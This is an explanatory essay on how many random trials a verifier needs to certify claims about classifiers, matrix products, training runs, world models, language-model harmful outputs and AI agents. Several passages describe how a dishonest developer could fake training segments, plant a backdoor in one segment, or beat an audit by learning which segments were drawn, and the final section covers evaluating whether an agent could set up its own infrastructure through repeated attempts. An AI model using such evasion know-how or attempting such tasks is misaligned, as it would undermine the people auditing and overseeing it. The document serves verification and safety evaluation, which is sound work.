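This helps only if the classifier behaves similarly at nearby points. Suppose the classifier gives each label a score, and define its margin as the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other. The label can change only where the margin is zero or less. If moving a distance η never changes the margin by more than Lη, for some known constant L, then a margin above Lη at every point of the cover means that no perturbation changes the label. Without such an L, the label could change between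 these points, and testing the cover would not reveal it. An L estimated from samples isn't enough, because the margin might change faster in places that weren't sampled.

We can count the points by scaling the perturbations so that each of the d numbers runs from 0 to 1, and defining the distance between two perturbations as the largest difference in any one number. With η = 0.05, ten evenly spaced values per number are enough, which makes 10^d points. The logarithm of this count is about 2.3d, so it grows only linearly with the dimension. Halving η adds 0.69d to the logarithm.

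However, a verifier who draws uniformly from the cover hits any given point with probability 1/10^d. With four numbers, she again has 10,000 cases in which one may fail, and with a hundred, she would need more trials than she could ever run.

Covers are more useful when there are infinitely many candidates. Suppose a classifier has d adjustable parameters, each between 0 and 1, and the claim is that it fails on fewer than 5% of cases. Any false claim then has p of at least 0.05, however many candidates there are. The verifier covers the parameter settings with 10^d points and uses bound B with M = 10^d. For δ = 1%, the verifier needs 4,579 draws when d = 100 and 9,068 when d = 200.

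She also needs a stricter test, since the developer's classifier probably isn't one of the points. If moving a distance η in the parameters changes the margin on any case by at most Lη, she accepts a classifier only if its margin is at least 2Lη on every draw. The nearest point of the cover then has a margin of at least Lη on every draw. By bound B, except with probability δ, that point's margin is below Lη on fewer than 5% of all cases. Those cases include every one where the developer's classifier has a negative margin, so it also fails on fewer than 5%.

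Linear growth in d is practical for a hundred parameters. For a neural network with a million parameters, the same calculation gives about 45 million draws, and more if a large L requires a smaller η.

### ε-nets and VC dimension

Another approach needs no smoothness. It limits the shapes that a set of failures can have, and it ignores failures rarer than ε.

Suppose we know a classifier's confidence in the label it gives each input, and its robustness at that input, meaning the distance to the nearest input with a different label. We call an input bad if the confidence is at least κ and the robustness is below ρ. Each choice of κ and ρ defines a set of bad inputs, called a range, and there are infinitely many choices. An ε-net is a set of points that includes at least one point from every range with probability ε or more. So if an ε-net contains no bad inputs for a given κ and ρ, the bad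 inputs for that choice have total probability below ε.

The number of random draws needed for an ε-net depends on the VC dimension of the ranges, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the ranges can pick out every subset. The ranges here have VC dimension 2. They can pick out every subset of two inputs when one has low confidence and low robustness and the other has high confidence and high robustness. A high κ picks out only the second, a low ρ picks out only the first, and other choices pick out both or neither. This is impossible with three inputs, because any range that contains the input with the lowest confidence and the input with the highest robustness contains all three, so at least one input can't be left out.

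To see why this makes a union bound possible, imagine that the verifier draws s inputs and then another s.

1. If her first sample misses some range with probability at least ε, the second sample probably contains at least εs/2 inputs from it.
2. Now take the 2s inputs together and split them at random into two halves. The chance that all of those εs/2 or more inputs land in the second half is at most 2^(−εs/2).
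3. Many ranges contain exactly the same inputs out of the 2s, and the proof needs to count them only once. With VC dimension d, there are at most (2s)^d different selections.

The union bound therefore has at most (2s)^d terms, and d ln(2s) takes the place of ln M. After a small correction for the word "probably" in step 1, the sample is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−εs/8))).

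Since s appears on both sides, one has to solve this numerically. For ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.5% and d = 2, the answer is 989,534 draws. Bound A would need 52,981 draws for a single κ and ρ fixed in advance, so covering all the infinitely many choices at once takes about 19 times as many.

### Certifying robustness across all inputs

The sample of 989,534 comes from *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* by Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), who use ε-nets to certify image classifiers. For each sampled image, they call an oracle, a procedure they assume can report the classifier's robustness at that image.

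Bounding how often a confident prediction is fragile requires dividing by the share of inputs on which the classifier is that confident. The theorem has a parameter p_min, the smallest share it allows as a divisor, and uses the sample to find how high the confidence threshold κ can go before the share might fall below p_min. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every ρ and every κ up to that limit: if the sample contains no image with confidence at least κ and robustness below ρ, then among inputs with confidence at least κ, the share with robustness below ρ is less than ε/p_min. With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, this bound is 1%, a hundred times ε.

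The ranges involve only confidence and robustness, so the sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of labels or the size of the network, though the computation needed for each oracle call does. One of the oracles, projected gradient descent (PGD), looks for a nearby image with a different label by taking many small steps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it takes up to 500 steps per image, so a run could need nearly half a billion steps. For the largest network tested, with about 9.5 million parameters, a run took 39 minutes on average after standard training and 308 minutes after training aimed at robustness.

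Blohm and colleagues tested the guarantee on 40 networks, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each of 230 runs, they computed robustness bounds from one set of images and checked them on 10,000 others. The results were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs. These included 78 of the 80 runs with auto_LiRPA, a tool that computes a proven lower bound on robustness, and 133 of the 150 with PGD, though the PGD runs had to meet a stricter limit of 1% rather than 5%.

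The failure rate was 19 in 230, or about 8%, while δ was 1%. Blohm and colleagues suggest that most of the failures come from particular data splits that may not represent the rest. Without those splits, they count 5 failures in 180 runs, which they consider close to δ. That explanation is plausible, but they chose which splits to exclude after seeing the results. Their estimates from 10,000 test images are also noisy, so some apparent failures may be due to chance.

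The more serious problem is that their 989,534 images weren't independent. They drew repeatedly from a validation set of roughly ten thousand and added random noise each time. They prove a version of the theorem for samples from the wrong distribution. If the sampled and true distributions differ by at most Λ in the probability of any event, the guaranteed share becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With their settings for PGD, Λ = 0.001 raises it from 1% to 12%, and Λ = 0.005 raises it above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. They give no estimate of Λ for their noisy images, so the evidence that the bounds work on real images comes from the tests, not the theorem.

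The guarantee also depends on the oracle. auto_LiRPA can err only by underestimating robustness, which is safe. PGD may miss the nearest image with a different label and overestimate robustness, so a certificate based on it describes only how often that particular search would find a close counterexample.

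## Finding the chance that one trial exposes a counterexample

The bounds give the number of trials for a given p, but they don't supply p itself. The classifier example used an assumed value. A verifier can justify a value of p by proving it from the structure of the problem, deciding how much fraud or error her check must catch, accepting a tolerance, or estimating it from known faults. The same p gives the same number of trials in each case, but the meaning of the certificate depends on how she justified p.

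### Proof: Freivalds' check

Suppose a contractor multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, and claims that their product is C. Recomputing AB by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier could instead recompute a few random entries, but if only one of the million entries in C is wrong, each check has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the error.

Rusins Freivalds published a much better check in 1977. The verifier makes a vector r by flipping a fair coin 1,000 times and writing 0 or 1 for each flip. She multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is correct, the two final vectors are equal.

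If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. Call it D_jk, for row j and column k. The trial exposes the error if any entry of Dr is nonzero, and the jth entry of Dr is

D_jk r_k + (the rest of row j, each entry times its own coin flip).

Once every coin except the kth has landed, the part in brackets is a fixed number. The whole entry equals that number if r_k is 0, and that number plus D_jk if r_k is 1. These two values differ, so at most one is zero. So at least one of the two equally likely results of the kth coin exposes the error, and p is at least 1/2.

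A check with seven random vectors misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/128, which is below 1%. Each vector takes about three million multiplications, so the check needs about 2% as many multiplications as recomputing the product. This percentage falls as the matrices grow. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, timed a ten-vector version on an Nvidia H100 chip. The check added 185% to the time for a product of size 1,024, but only 0.48% for one of size 32,768.

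The proof covers every wrong C, including one the contractor designed to pass, provided he commits to C before the verifier draws r. If he knew r in advance, he could easily find a wrong C that gives the right answer for that vector. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the check to a product supplied by a language model and show that p stays at 1/2 however the model has answered earlier questions. They contrast this kind of bound, which comes from the structure of the task, with bounds calibrated on data, which are only as good as the match between those data and later cases. A certificate based on a proof needs no tolerance and covers the claim itself, with error probability at most δ.

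If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime q, the verifier can do better by drawing each entry of r from all q possible values. Only one value of r_k makes the jth entry zero, so a trial misses with probability at most 1/q. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on outsourcing language model computations, gives this version and points out that the check takes as long as the multiplication itself when the contractor multiplies a matrix by a single vector.

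*SLIP-SEC* (2025) avoids this by multiplying the random vectors by the network's weights in advance. It checks every layer of a network with k random vectors, and by the union bound the chance of missing an error anywhere in L layers is at most L/q^k. With 100 layers, one vector per layer and a prime q near two billion, this bound is about one in 20 million.

Most neural networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so even a correct product leaves a small difference between the two answers. The verifier must therefore accept differences up to some threshold. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets the threshold at three times the largest difference observed in correct runs. The check rejected a deliberately corrupted product because its difference was 0.00201, above the threshold of 0.00061.

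Smaller errors can pass, so the value 1/2 no longer holds for every wrong product. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) gives a bound for vectors with normally distributed entries. If t is the threshold, σ measures the size of the error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, K vectors all miss with probability at most

(2Φ(t/σ) − 1)^K.

An error with σ equal to t passes the check on one vector with probability 68%, so the verifier needs 13 vectors to catch it with probability 99%. If σ is ten times t, two vectors are enough. If σ is a tenth of t, the check is practically useless. The verifier can still get p from the theorem, but only after deciding how small an error she wants to catch.

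### A stated amount of fraud: SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) considers a scientist who wants to know whether another scientist trained a neural network the way he says he did. Repeating the whole run wouldn't show this, because two honest runs from different random starting points end with different weights. But a short stretch of training gives the same result each time, apart from rounding, if it starts from the same saved weights and uses the same data in the same order.

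The first scientist therefore divides his run into segments of 50 training steps. He saves the weights at the start and end of each, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of them so that he can't change them later without being noticed. The verifier draws k segments at random and re-runs them. For each segment, she divides the distance between her final weights and his by the distance the weights moved during her re-run. She rejects the run if this ratio exceeds a limit she set by re-running segments of her own training.

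In the experiments, the cheating scientist stopped training early and submitted his last real weights as both the start and the end of every remaining segment. The ratio is exactly 1 in those segments because the weights don't change. The limit was never above 0.84, so any wholly fabricated segment the verifier drew would fail.

If a share s of the segments is fabricated, each draw finds one with probability s. So p = s, and all k draws miss with probability at most

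(1 − s)^k.

The true probability is slightly lower, because the verifier never draws the same segment twice. Nguyen and colleagues tested the bound with k = 10 on three types of small network, using 45 fabricated runs for each type and each value of s.

| Share of the run fabricated | Bound on the share that pass | Measured, lowest to highest network type |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
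| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% pass rate comes from a convolutional network that distinguishes cats from dogs. Of its 45 runs with 10% of segments fabricated, 22 passed (95% interval 35% to 63%). Nguyen and colleagues traced every pass and found that in 21 of the 22, none of the ten draws had landed on a fabricated segment. Such misses therefore occurred in 47% of the runs, while their exact probability for this network's 83 segments is 30%. If the 45 sets of draws were independent, 21 or more misses would occur about 1.4% of the time. A result this unusual is more likely to appear in at least one of three network types than in a single one, so chance is a possible explanation, though not a very convincing one.

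The bound does not account for the remaining pass, because its formula treats every segment as either genuine or fabricated. A partly fabricated segment can pass when the limit is loose. Here the verifier had drawn the segment in which the scientist stopped training. The scientist had computed the first 35 of its 50 steps, so the ratio was 0.58, below that run's limit of 0.65.

The number of segments the verifier re-runs, k, depends on how much fabrication she wants to catch and how reliably. To catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated, she needs 0.9^k ≤ 0.05, which gives k = 29. Re-running 29 segments took between one and four seconds for these networks, which had at most about 500,000 weights. The whole procedure still takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the network once, mainly because the verifier also does a full training run herself.

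Her certificate covers runs in which at least 10% of the segments are fabricated. A run with only 1% fabricated still passes 29 draws about three times in four. Whether that matters depends on the cheater's motive. A scientist who wants to save computing time gains little by faking 1% of a run, so 10% is a sensible limit for him. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off, may need to tamper with only one segment. Ten draws would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of finding that segment, depending on the length of the run. Some of the simulated cheats corrupted every training step, for example by mislabeling part of the data. Every segment was then wrong, so p was 1 and none passed.

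The bound also requires that the scientist can't see the draws until he has committed the whole run. To save storage, SciCheck has him commit one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a time. If he also learns after each epoch which segments the verifier has drawn, he can wait until all k have come up and then fabricate the rest without risk. Nguyen and colleagues point out this weakness. They also note that the protocol doesn't yet force the segments to form a single run ending at the submitted network, so the scientist could commit segments from one run and submit a network from another.

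### A chosen tolerance

A verifier with no theorem and no particular fraud in mind can fall back on a tolerance. As before, she finds the smallest one that K clean draws support by setting (1 − ε)^K equal to δ. Taking the Kth root gives

ε = 1 − δ^(1/K).

Setting p = ε in the bounds means that the certificate supports only the conclusion that failures are rarer than ε. The formula for SciCheck is the same, and its 29 draws support a tolerance of 10%. The verifier of a training run had a reason to think that faking less than 10% would not be worthwhile, whereas a tolerance alone is only a limit on what the test could detect.

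For small ε, a simpler bound is ε ≤ ln(1/δ)/K, which follows from δ^(1/K) = e^(−ln(1/δ)/K) and e^(−x) ≥ 1 − x. For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which gives the rule of three: after K clean draws, the failing share is below 3/K at the 95% confidence level.

| Clean draws | Exact tolerance at δ = 5% | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

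The rule always errs on the safe side. For δ = 1%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Control engineers use the same calculation for a slightly different purpose. They design a controller for a machine whose mass, friction and other properties they know only approximately, and want to know how badly it could perform. Finding the true worst case is often too hard to compute. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, worked out in 1997 how many random samples would do instead. The engineer draws N random sets of properties, computes the performance for each (higher numbers being worse) and records the worst result, γ. As Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems*, restate the theorem, if

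N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, performance is worse than γ for at most a share ε of the possible properties. This is bound A with ε in place of p. For ε = δ = 1%, the engineer needs 459 simulations, whether the machine has two uncertain properties or two hundred.

The proof doesn't need a union bound over the infinitely many values γ could have taken, even though γ comes from the same samples that support the claim about it. If performance varies continuously, the worst share ε of all cases is a fixed set that doesn't depend on the samples. If at least one sample lands in this set, γ is at least as bad as the mildest case in it, so at most a share ε of cases can be worse than γ. The conclusion can fail only if all N samples miss the set, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) adds that no smaller N is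 enough for continuous distributions, and credits Khargonekar and Tikku with finding the result independently.

In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) apply the result to robots whose movements are partly random. They draw a starting position and controller settings, run the robot once and score how safely it behaved. If all N runs are safe, they can state with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N that the "weighted volume" of unsafe conditions is at most ε. A starting condition from which one run in ten goes wrong counts as a tenth of an unsafe one. The bound therefore allows for a few starting positions from which the robot always crashes, or many from which it occasionally does.

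Akella and colleagues also tested the underlying bound 360 times on distributions with known answers, and it held every time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the theorem implied at most about one expected failure across all the tests. Each test used 5,000 samples, and the formula allowed a noticeable chance of failure, 0.7% per test, only in the 90 tests with ε = 0.1%.

### An estimate from planted faults

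The remaining option is to measure p. The verifier can take a working classifier, alter it so that it fails on some rewordings, and count how often a trial exposes the fault. She can also run a pilot on older classifiers she knows to be faulty. She can't run the pilot on the classifier she wants to certify, because the first failure would already show that it is faulty.

Suppose a tester plants a fault and 100 trials expose it ten times. She should set p to a lower confidence limit rather than to 0.1, since the true value may be lower than 0.1. The limit may still be too high, and the chance of that counts toward her error allowance, δ. If δ = 5%, she might allow 2.5% for a limit that is too high and 2.5% for missing the fault in the real check. By the union bound, the total chance of error is then at most 5%, provided that she makes fresh draws for the real check. Alamo and colleagues divide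 δ in the same way among successive rounds of testing.

For ten successes in 100 trials, the exact lower limit on p is 4.9%, allowing a 2.5% chance that the limit is too high. With p = 0.049 and the remaining 2.5% allowed for the check, she needs 74 trials. If she had used p = 0.1 and the full 5%, she would have stopped at 29 trials, which would miss the fault 23% of the time if the true p were 0.049.

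This accounts for sampling error, but not for the possibility that real faults differ from the planted ones. Veit planted errors of different sizes in single entries of a matrix product and applied a floating-point version of Freivalds' check, with 20 random vectors per run and 40 runs for each size. The check caught none of the errors at half its threshold or less, between 48% and 83% at the threshold, and all of them at one and a half times the threshold or more. A tester would therefore conclude that the check never works if the planted errors were all small, or that it never fails if they were all large.

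Planted faults are likely to be easier to detect than real ones. People plant faults they can think of, and they tend to design their checks with the same faults in mind. Real faults have also survived earlier testing. If a developer tries 50 random rewordings before release and repairs whatever fails, a fault that each rewording exposes with probability 0.2 survives about once in 70,000 cases. A fault that each rewording exposes with probability 0.001 survives 95% of the time, so the faults that reach the verifier are mostly ones that random draws rarely find.

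The SciCheck experiment is a test with planted fraud, in which the forger used one crude method, copying the same weights repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers constructed training records that pass re-execution, using fewer resources than honest training requires, but they didn't test their own check against such attackers.

Averaging over several kinds of fault adds another problem, because the bounds need a p that holds for the fault that is present. Suppose half of all faults have p = 0.19 and the other half have p = 0.01. The average is 0.1, so a pilot on a mixture of them could easily produce the ten successes above. After 74 trials, the check catches almost all faults of the first kind but misses 48% of the second. It therefore misses about 24% of all faults, almost five times the 5% the verifier allowed. More pilot trials on the mixture would only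 estimate the average more precisely, so she needs to estimate p separately for the hardest kind.

Veit addresses this by requiring subtle planted faults. Under his rules, a test for one of the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips must reject at least one faulty version that passes ordinary functional tests. He calls this the minimum evidence that a test is meaningful, not a proof. I think a measured p should be treated with the same caution. It supports a certificate against faults that are at least as easy to find as the planted ones, and δ doesn't include the chance that real faults are harder to find.

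### Sampling likely failures more often

A verifier can also raise p by changing how she draws. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 rewordings change the label. Uniform draws have p = 0.005, and she needs 919 of them to expose the classifier with probability 99%. Now suppose she suspects the 1,000 rewordings that contain a misspelling, and 40 of the 50 failures are in fact among them. For each draw she flips a coin. On heads she picks from the misspelled rewordings, and on tails from the whole list. Then

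p = 1/2 × 40/1,000 + 1/2 × 50/10,000 = 0.0225,

and 203 draws are enough.

If she is wrong and none of the failures involves a misspelling, only the draws from the whole list can expose a failure. Then p is 0.0025 and she needs 1,840 draws, about twice as many as with uniform sampling. She doesn't know whether she is right, so unless she has independent grounds for her suspicion, only 0.0025 is safe to use in the bound.

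Zhang and colleagues prove a general lower bound on p. If a verifier uses a reference method with detection probability ρ in a share λ of her trials, p is at least λρ, however she chooses the other trials, even if she bases them on what she has seen so far. Clever questions in those other trials can expose a false claim sooner, but they don't improve the guarantee unless she can prove something about their chance of detecting one.

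Their example is a conference schedule of ten sessions with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. A person checks one requirement per round and is right 90% of the time. If she picks the requirement at random in a fifth of the rounds and chooses it herself in the rest, the chance p that a round exposes a violated requirement is at least 0.9 × 0.2/100 = 0.0018. She would then need 1,663 rounds without finding a violation to keep the chance of missing one to 5%. Picking at random every time reduces this to 332 rounds, and carefully checking all 100 requirements would take fewer still.

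Weighted draws also change the meaning of the tolerance ε, which becomes a share of the weighted distribution rather than of the list. For example, 59 clean draws support a tolerance of 5%. With the coin-flip method, each misspelled rewording has a probability of 0.00055 per draw, and each of the others has a probability of 0.00005. The table shows how many failures are still possible under the certificate if they all lie in one group.

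| How she draws | Most failures possible among the 1,000 misspelled | Most failures possible among the other 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from the list | 499 | 499 |
| Half the time from the misspelled ones | 90 | 999 |

The weighted certificate is much stronger for misspellings and weaker for everything else, but neither certificate is more correct. A certificate that states ε without the sampling distribution is incomplete, because a reader can't tell which of these rows applies.

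Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, asked which distribution is "reasonable" when engineers know only the range of each uncertain property. They defined two worst-case criteria for the choice and used them to support uniform sampling. A verifier testing a spam filter may know more than the range. To estimate how often ordinary senders will trip the filter, she should draw each rewording as often as people write it. A spammer chooses his wording on purpose, so the failure rate among ordinary messages does not limit how often he will pick a wording that fails.

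## Rare and hidden counterexamples

The spammer is an extreme case of a more general problem. A sampled check limits the failure rate for cases drawn the way the verifier draws them, but users, attackers and other programs choose their cases differently. Suppose 3,000 clean draws from the list of 10,000 rewordings support a tolerance of 0.1%, so that nine rewordings could still fail. If 2% of real messages use a particular one of those nine, it is 200 times as common in use as it was in testing, and the classifier fails on at least 2% of real messages.

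If no case is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, a tolerance of ε in testing limits the failure rate in use to cε. With c = 200, a tolerance of 0.1% allows a failure rate of up to 20% in use. A spammer who always sends the same failing rewording makes it 10,000 times as likely as a uniform draw does, which puts the bound above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Software that searches for good outcomes can also make failing cases much more likely, even if no one intends it.

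### World models with a missing rule

A world model is a program that predicts how a game or machine will respond to each action, so a planner can try out moves in advance. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models from the GPT-5.4 family write such programs from a game's rules and a sample of about 40 games played at random. He accepted a program if it reproduced every move in the sample. For small games with complete rules, the accepted programs were also right, or very nearly right, on the positions the planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, he confirmed this on all 5,478 reachable positions.

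To make the test fail, he needed a rule that random players rarely trigger and competent players often do. He took a chess-like game on a five-by-five board that stops after 100 moves, and added the rule that if both generals are still on the board at that point, the side with more pieces wins. The rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. He estimates that it decides about half of competent games. That looks too high, since only 27.5% of competent games reached the move limit in his direct measurement, but that is still about four times the 6.7% of random games that did.

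The probability that N random games all miss the rule is (1 − r)^N, which is Bound A's formula with the exact rate r in place of a lower bound. For r = 2.5% and N = 40, this probability is 36%.

Aguilar Martín then measured how much a miss lowers a planner's score. Against an opponent with the true rules, a planner whose model lacked the new rule scored 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, while a planner with the full rules scored 49.5%, a difference of 9.1 points (95% interval 6.5 to 11.7). The faulty model agreed with the real game on at least 98% of the positions the planner visited, so the fault was almost invisible in its average accuracy. Multiplying the 9.1-point loss by the chance of a miss in a 40-game test gives an expected loss of about 3.3 points.

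The language models produced the same failure when he left the rule out of their instructions. Nine of the 20 programs passed the test, and in all nine cases the rule had decided none of the sampled games. All ten programs whose samples included a game decided by the rule failed. Sampling 180 random games instead of 40 would have cut the probability of a miss to 1%.

Adding more random games helps little when random play almost never reaches the situations the model gets wrong. To demonstrate this, he built Beacon, a game with hidden information, and a faulty model of it. The model passed all 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games, but the planner that relied on it lost every game. When he replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner, the test found four mismatches and rejected the model. He designed Beacon to produce this failure, so it proves that the failure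 is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Using a planner's game in the test also requires a planner that the verifier already trusts.

In a second study, Aguilar Martín used a simulated cart instead of board games, the same cart used to measure how tight the union bound is. The cart can collect a small reward on its left or a large one on its right, but a wall blocks the way to the large one. Depending on where the wall stands, the probability that a random run hits it ranges from 32% down to 0.24%. At 0.24%, a test of 40 random runs has a 91% chance of never hitting the wall.

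A planner whose model lacks the wall predicts that the cart will roll through to the larger reward, so it drives right. The cart gets stuck against the wall in every episode and misses essentially all the reward it could have earned. This happened at every wall position, however rarely random runs hit the wall. The planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome, and when the model lacks the wall, the best predictions are the wrong ones. The same pattern appeared with a pendulum that runs into a stop and with an object moving across a plane where certain patches freeze it. On the plane, random actions earned more than the planner in all 100 paired comparisons.

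Within the region it covered, the 40-run cart test could rule out an error as large as the missing wall for any model whose predictions vary smoothly enough. But only 1.9% of the planner's queries to its model fell in that region.

By a theorem in the first study, the loss in expected score from a faulty model is at most the probability that the planner queries it, at least once in a game, at a point where it is wrong. This is because, given the same random numbers, a planner with the faulty model and one with the true model make identical moves until the first such query. A planner makes many queries in each game, so this probability can be large even for a model that is right on 98% of the positions the planner visits, like the one in the board game.

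### Very low failure rates

Suppose a system may fail at most once in a billion uses. By the rule of three, the verifier needs about three billion clean runs to support that at the 95% confidence level:

K ≥ ln(1/0.05) / 10^(−9) ≈ 2.996 × 10^9.

At one run per second, this takes 95 years on one machine, or about 35 days on a thousand machines. The draws must also match real use almost perfectly. If the simulator leaves out a situation that arises once in a million uses and always makes the system fail, the true failure rate is a thousand times the certified one.

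Proving a program correct on some inputs can reduce the number of random trials needed. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the example of a safety monitor that receives a whole number x. Small values are much more common than large ones, and a fault can occur only when x is at least 50, which happens with probability 0.0057. An automated solver can prove in one step that the program is correct for every x below 50, but it can't settle the remaining cases, where the fault depends on a condition too complicated for it to analyze. A tester who then draws from all inputs learns nothing new from 99.43% of her draws. If she draws only from inputs of 50 and above, each draw is about 175 times as informative.

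The saving is easy to calculate for a clean run. If a proof covers everything except a part with probability w, an overall tolerance of ε requires a tolerance of only ε/w within that part. The number of draws falls to about

w ln(1/δ) / ε.

For the monitor, this reduces the number of runs from three billion to 17 million. If w is below ε, she needs no draws. The verifier who concentrated on misspelled rewordings risked missing failures elsewhere, but the proof removes that risk here.

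Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, estimates the failure rate as well as certifying clean runs. It repeatedly divides the inputs into regions along the program's branches, and at each step it uses either the solver or more sampling, whichever is expected to reduce uncertainty more for the computation required. On programs whose failures are rare but concentrated in a few regions, it needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. The method depends on knowing the input distribution well enough to calculate w. A formula gives it for the monitor, but nobody has such a formula for the messages people send to a spam filter.

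### Harmful outputs from language models

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a distribution it computes, so the same prompt can produce a million harmless answers and then a harmful one. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) look for upper and lower bounds on the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful answer.

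If plain sampling finds no harmful answers among n, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer has the upper end 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is the tolerance formula with α/2 in place of δ. The lower end is zero, because a model that never produces a harmful answer would give the same result. In one example, the sample contained no harmful answers at a moderate randomness setting, so the lower bound was zero. At a higher setting it contained four, and the bounds jumped each time one appeared. If the true probability is one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

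Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer by using the probabilities the model computes. All possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the probabilities along the way. Suppose a search finds a harmful beginning of three tokens with probabilities 0.001, 0.05 and 0.2, whose product is one in 100,000. Under the researchers' definition, an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so the probability of a harmful answer is at least one in 100,000. The probabilities of other harmful beginnings can be added to this bound, as long as no beginning is a continuation of another.

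To find such branches, they compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless answers, then push its choice of tokens in the harmful direction. This push only guides the search, and the probabilities in the bound come from the unaltered model. The bound therefore holds even if the direction is a poor guess, though it may then be close to zero. If the judge of harmfulness is right, the bound holds with certainty, whereas a Clopper–Pearson interval holds only at a chosen confidence level.

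A lower bound can refute a claim of safety but never support one. If a developer claims that harmful answers to a prompt are rarer than one in a million, the three tokens above are enough to disprove it. If the search finds nothing, the verifier still has only the upper bound from plain sampling. Both bounds apply only to that prompt.

### Sampled and provable circuits

To explain a neural network's behavior, researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that they think produces that behavior. They usually test a circuit by fixing the other components at constant or sampled values and checking that the output stays nearly the same on a set of example inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces this sampled test with a proof.

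They join the network to a copy of the circuit and run the combination through a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. One guarantee is that the outputs of the circuit and the full network differ by at most a stated amount on every input within a set distance of the examples. Another is that the circuit's output on the examples stays within a stated amount of the right output when the remaining components take any values they could reach over a whole region of inputs. Each guarantee covers infinitely many cases and needs neither a detection probability nor a tolerance for rare failures.

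Hadad and colleagues report that even infinitesimal changes to the input break the agreement for circuits found by sampling. Agreement at a finite set of examples is not evidence about the points between them, so the problem is more the choice of what to sample than sampling itself. A tester could also draw random points from the region around each example. This would expose widespread disagreement but could still miss a small pocket of it, which only the proof rules out.

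The proof has to be repeated as the circuit shrinks. A simple procedure starts with the whole network and tries to remove each component in turn, with a proof for each attempt. A network with 1,000 components therefore needs about 1,000 proofs. Repeating this process until no single component can be removed may take on the order of a million. A binary search needs only about ten, but it guarantees only that at least one component of the final circuit is essential. The experiments used vision networks that are standard in verification research, so they don't show whether such proofs are feasible for large language models.

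### Agents that can try many times

A small chance of success per attempt can become a large one if an agent tries often enough. To find out whether an AI agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure, some developers divide the task into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a clean sheet if every run fails. The paper works out what a clean sheet lets developers conclude about a campaign of B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone.

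The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a failure sends it back to the start. To finish a task with k milestones, it then needs k successes in a row, and within B attempts such a run can end at B − k + 1 different points. Each of these runs succeeds with probability at most p₁p₂…p_k, the product of the success probabilities at the milestones. By the union bound, the agent finishes with probability at most

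(B − k + 1) p₁p₂…p_k.

If it keeps all its progress instead, the k successes can come anywhere among the B attempts, so the factor in front becomes the number of ways to choose k of the B attempts, which is much larger. The main theorem for finite budgets covers both cases and everything between them, including tasks with a few checkpoints that save progress.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a result that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They allow a 2.5% error, so they consider every set of milestone success probabilities for which forty failures have at least a 2.5% chance of occurring. The product of the four probabilities is largest, about 0.006%, when each equals 1 − 40^(−1/40), or 8.8%. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the formula shows that the chance of finishing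 stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same forty failures show that the chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts.

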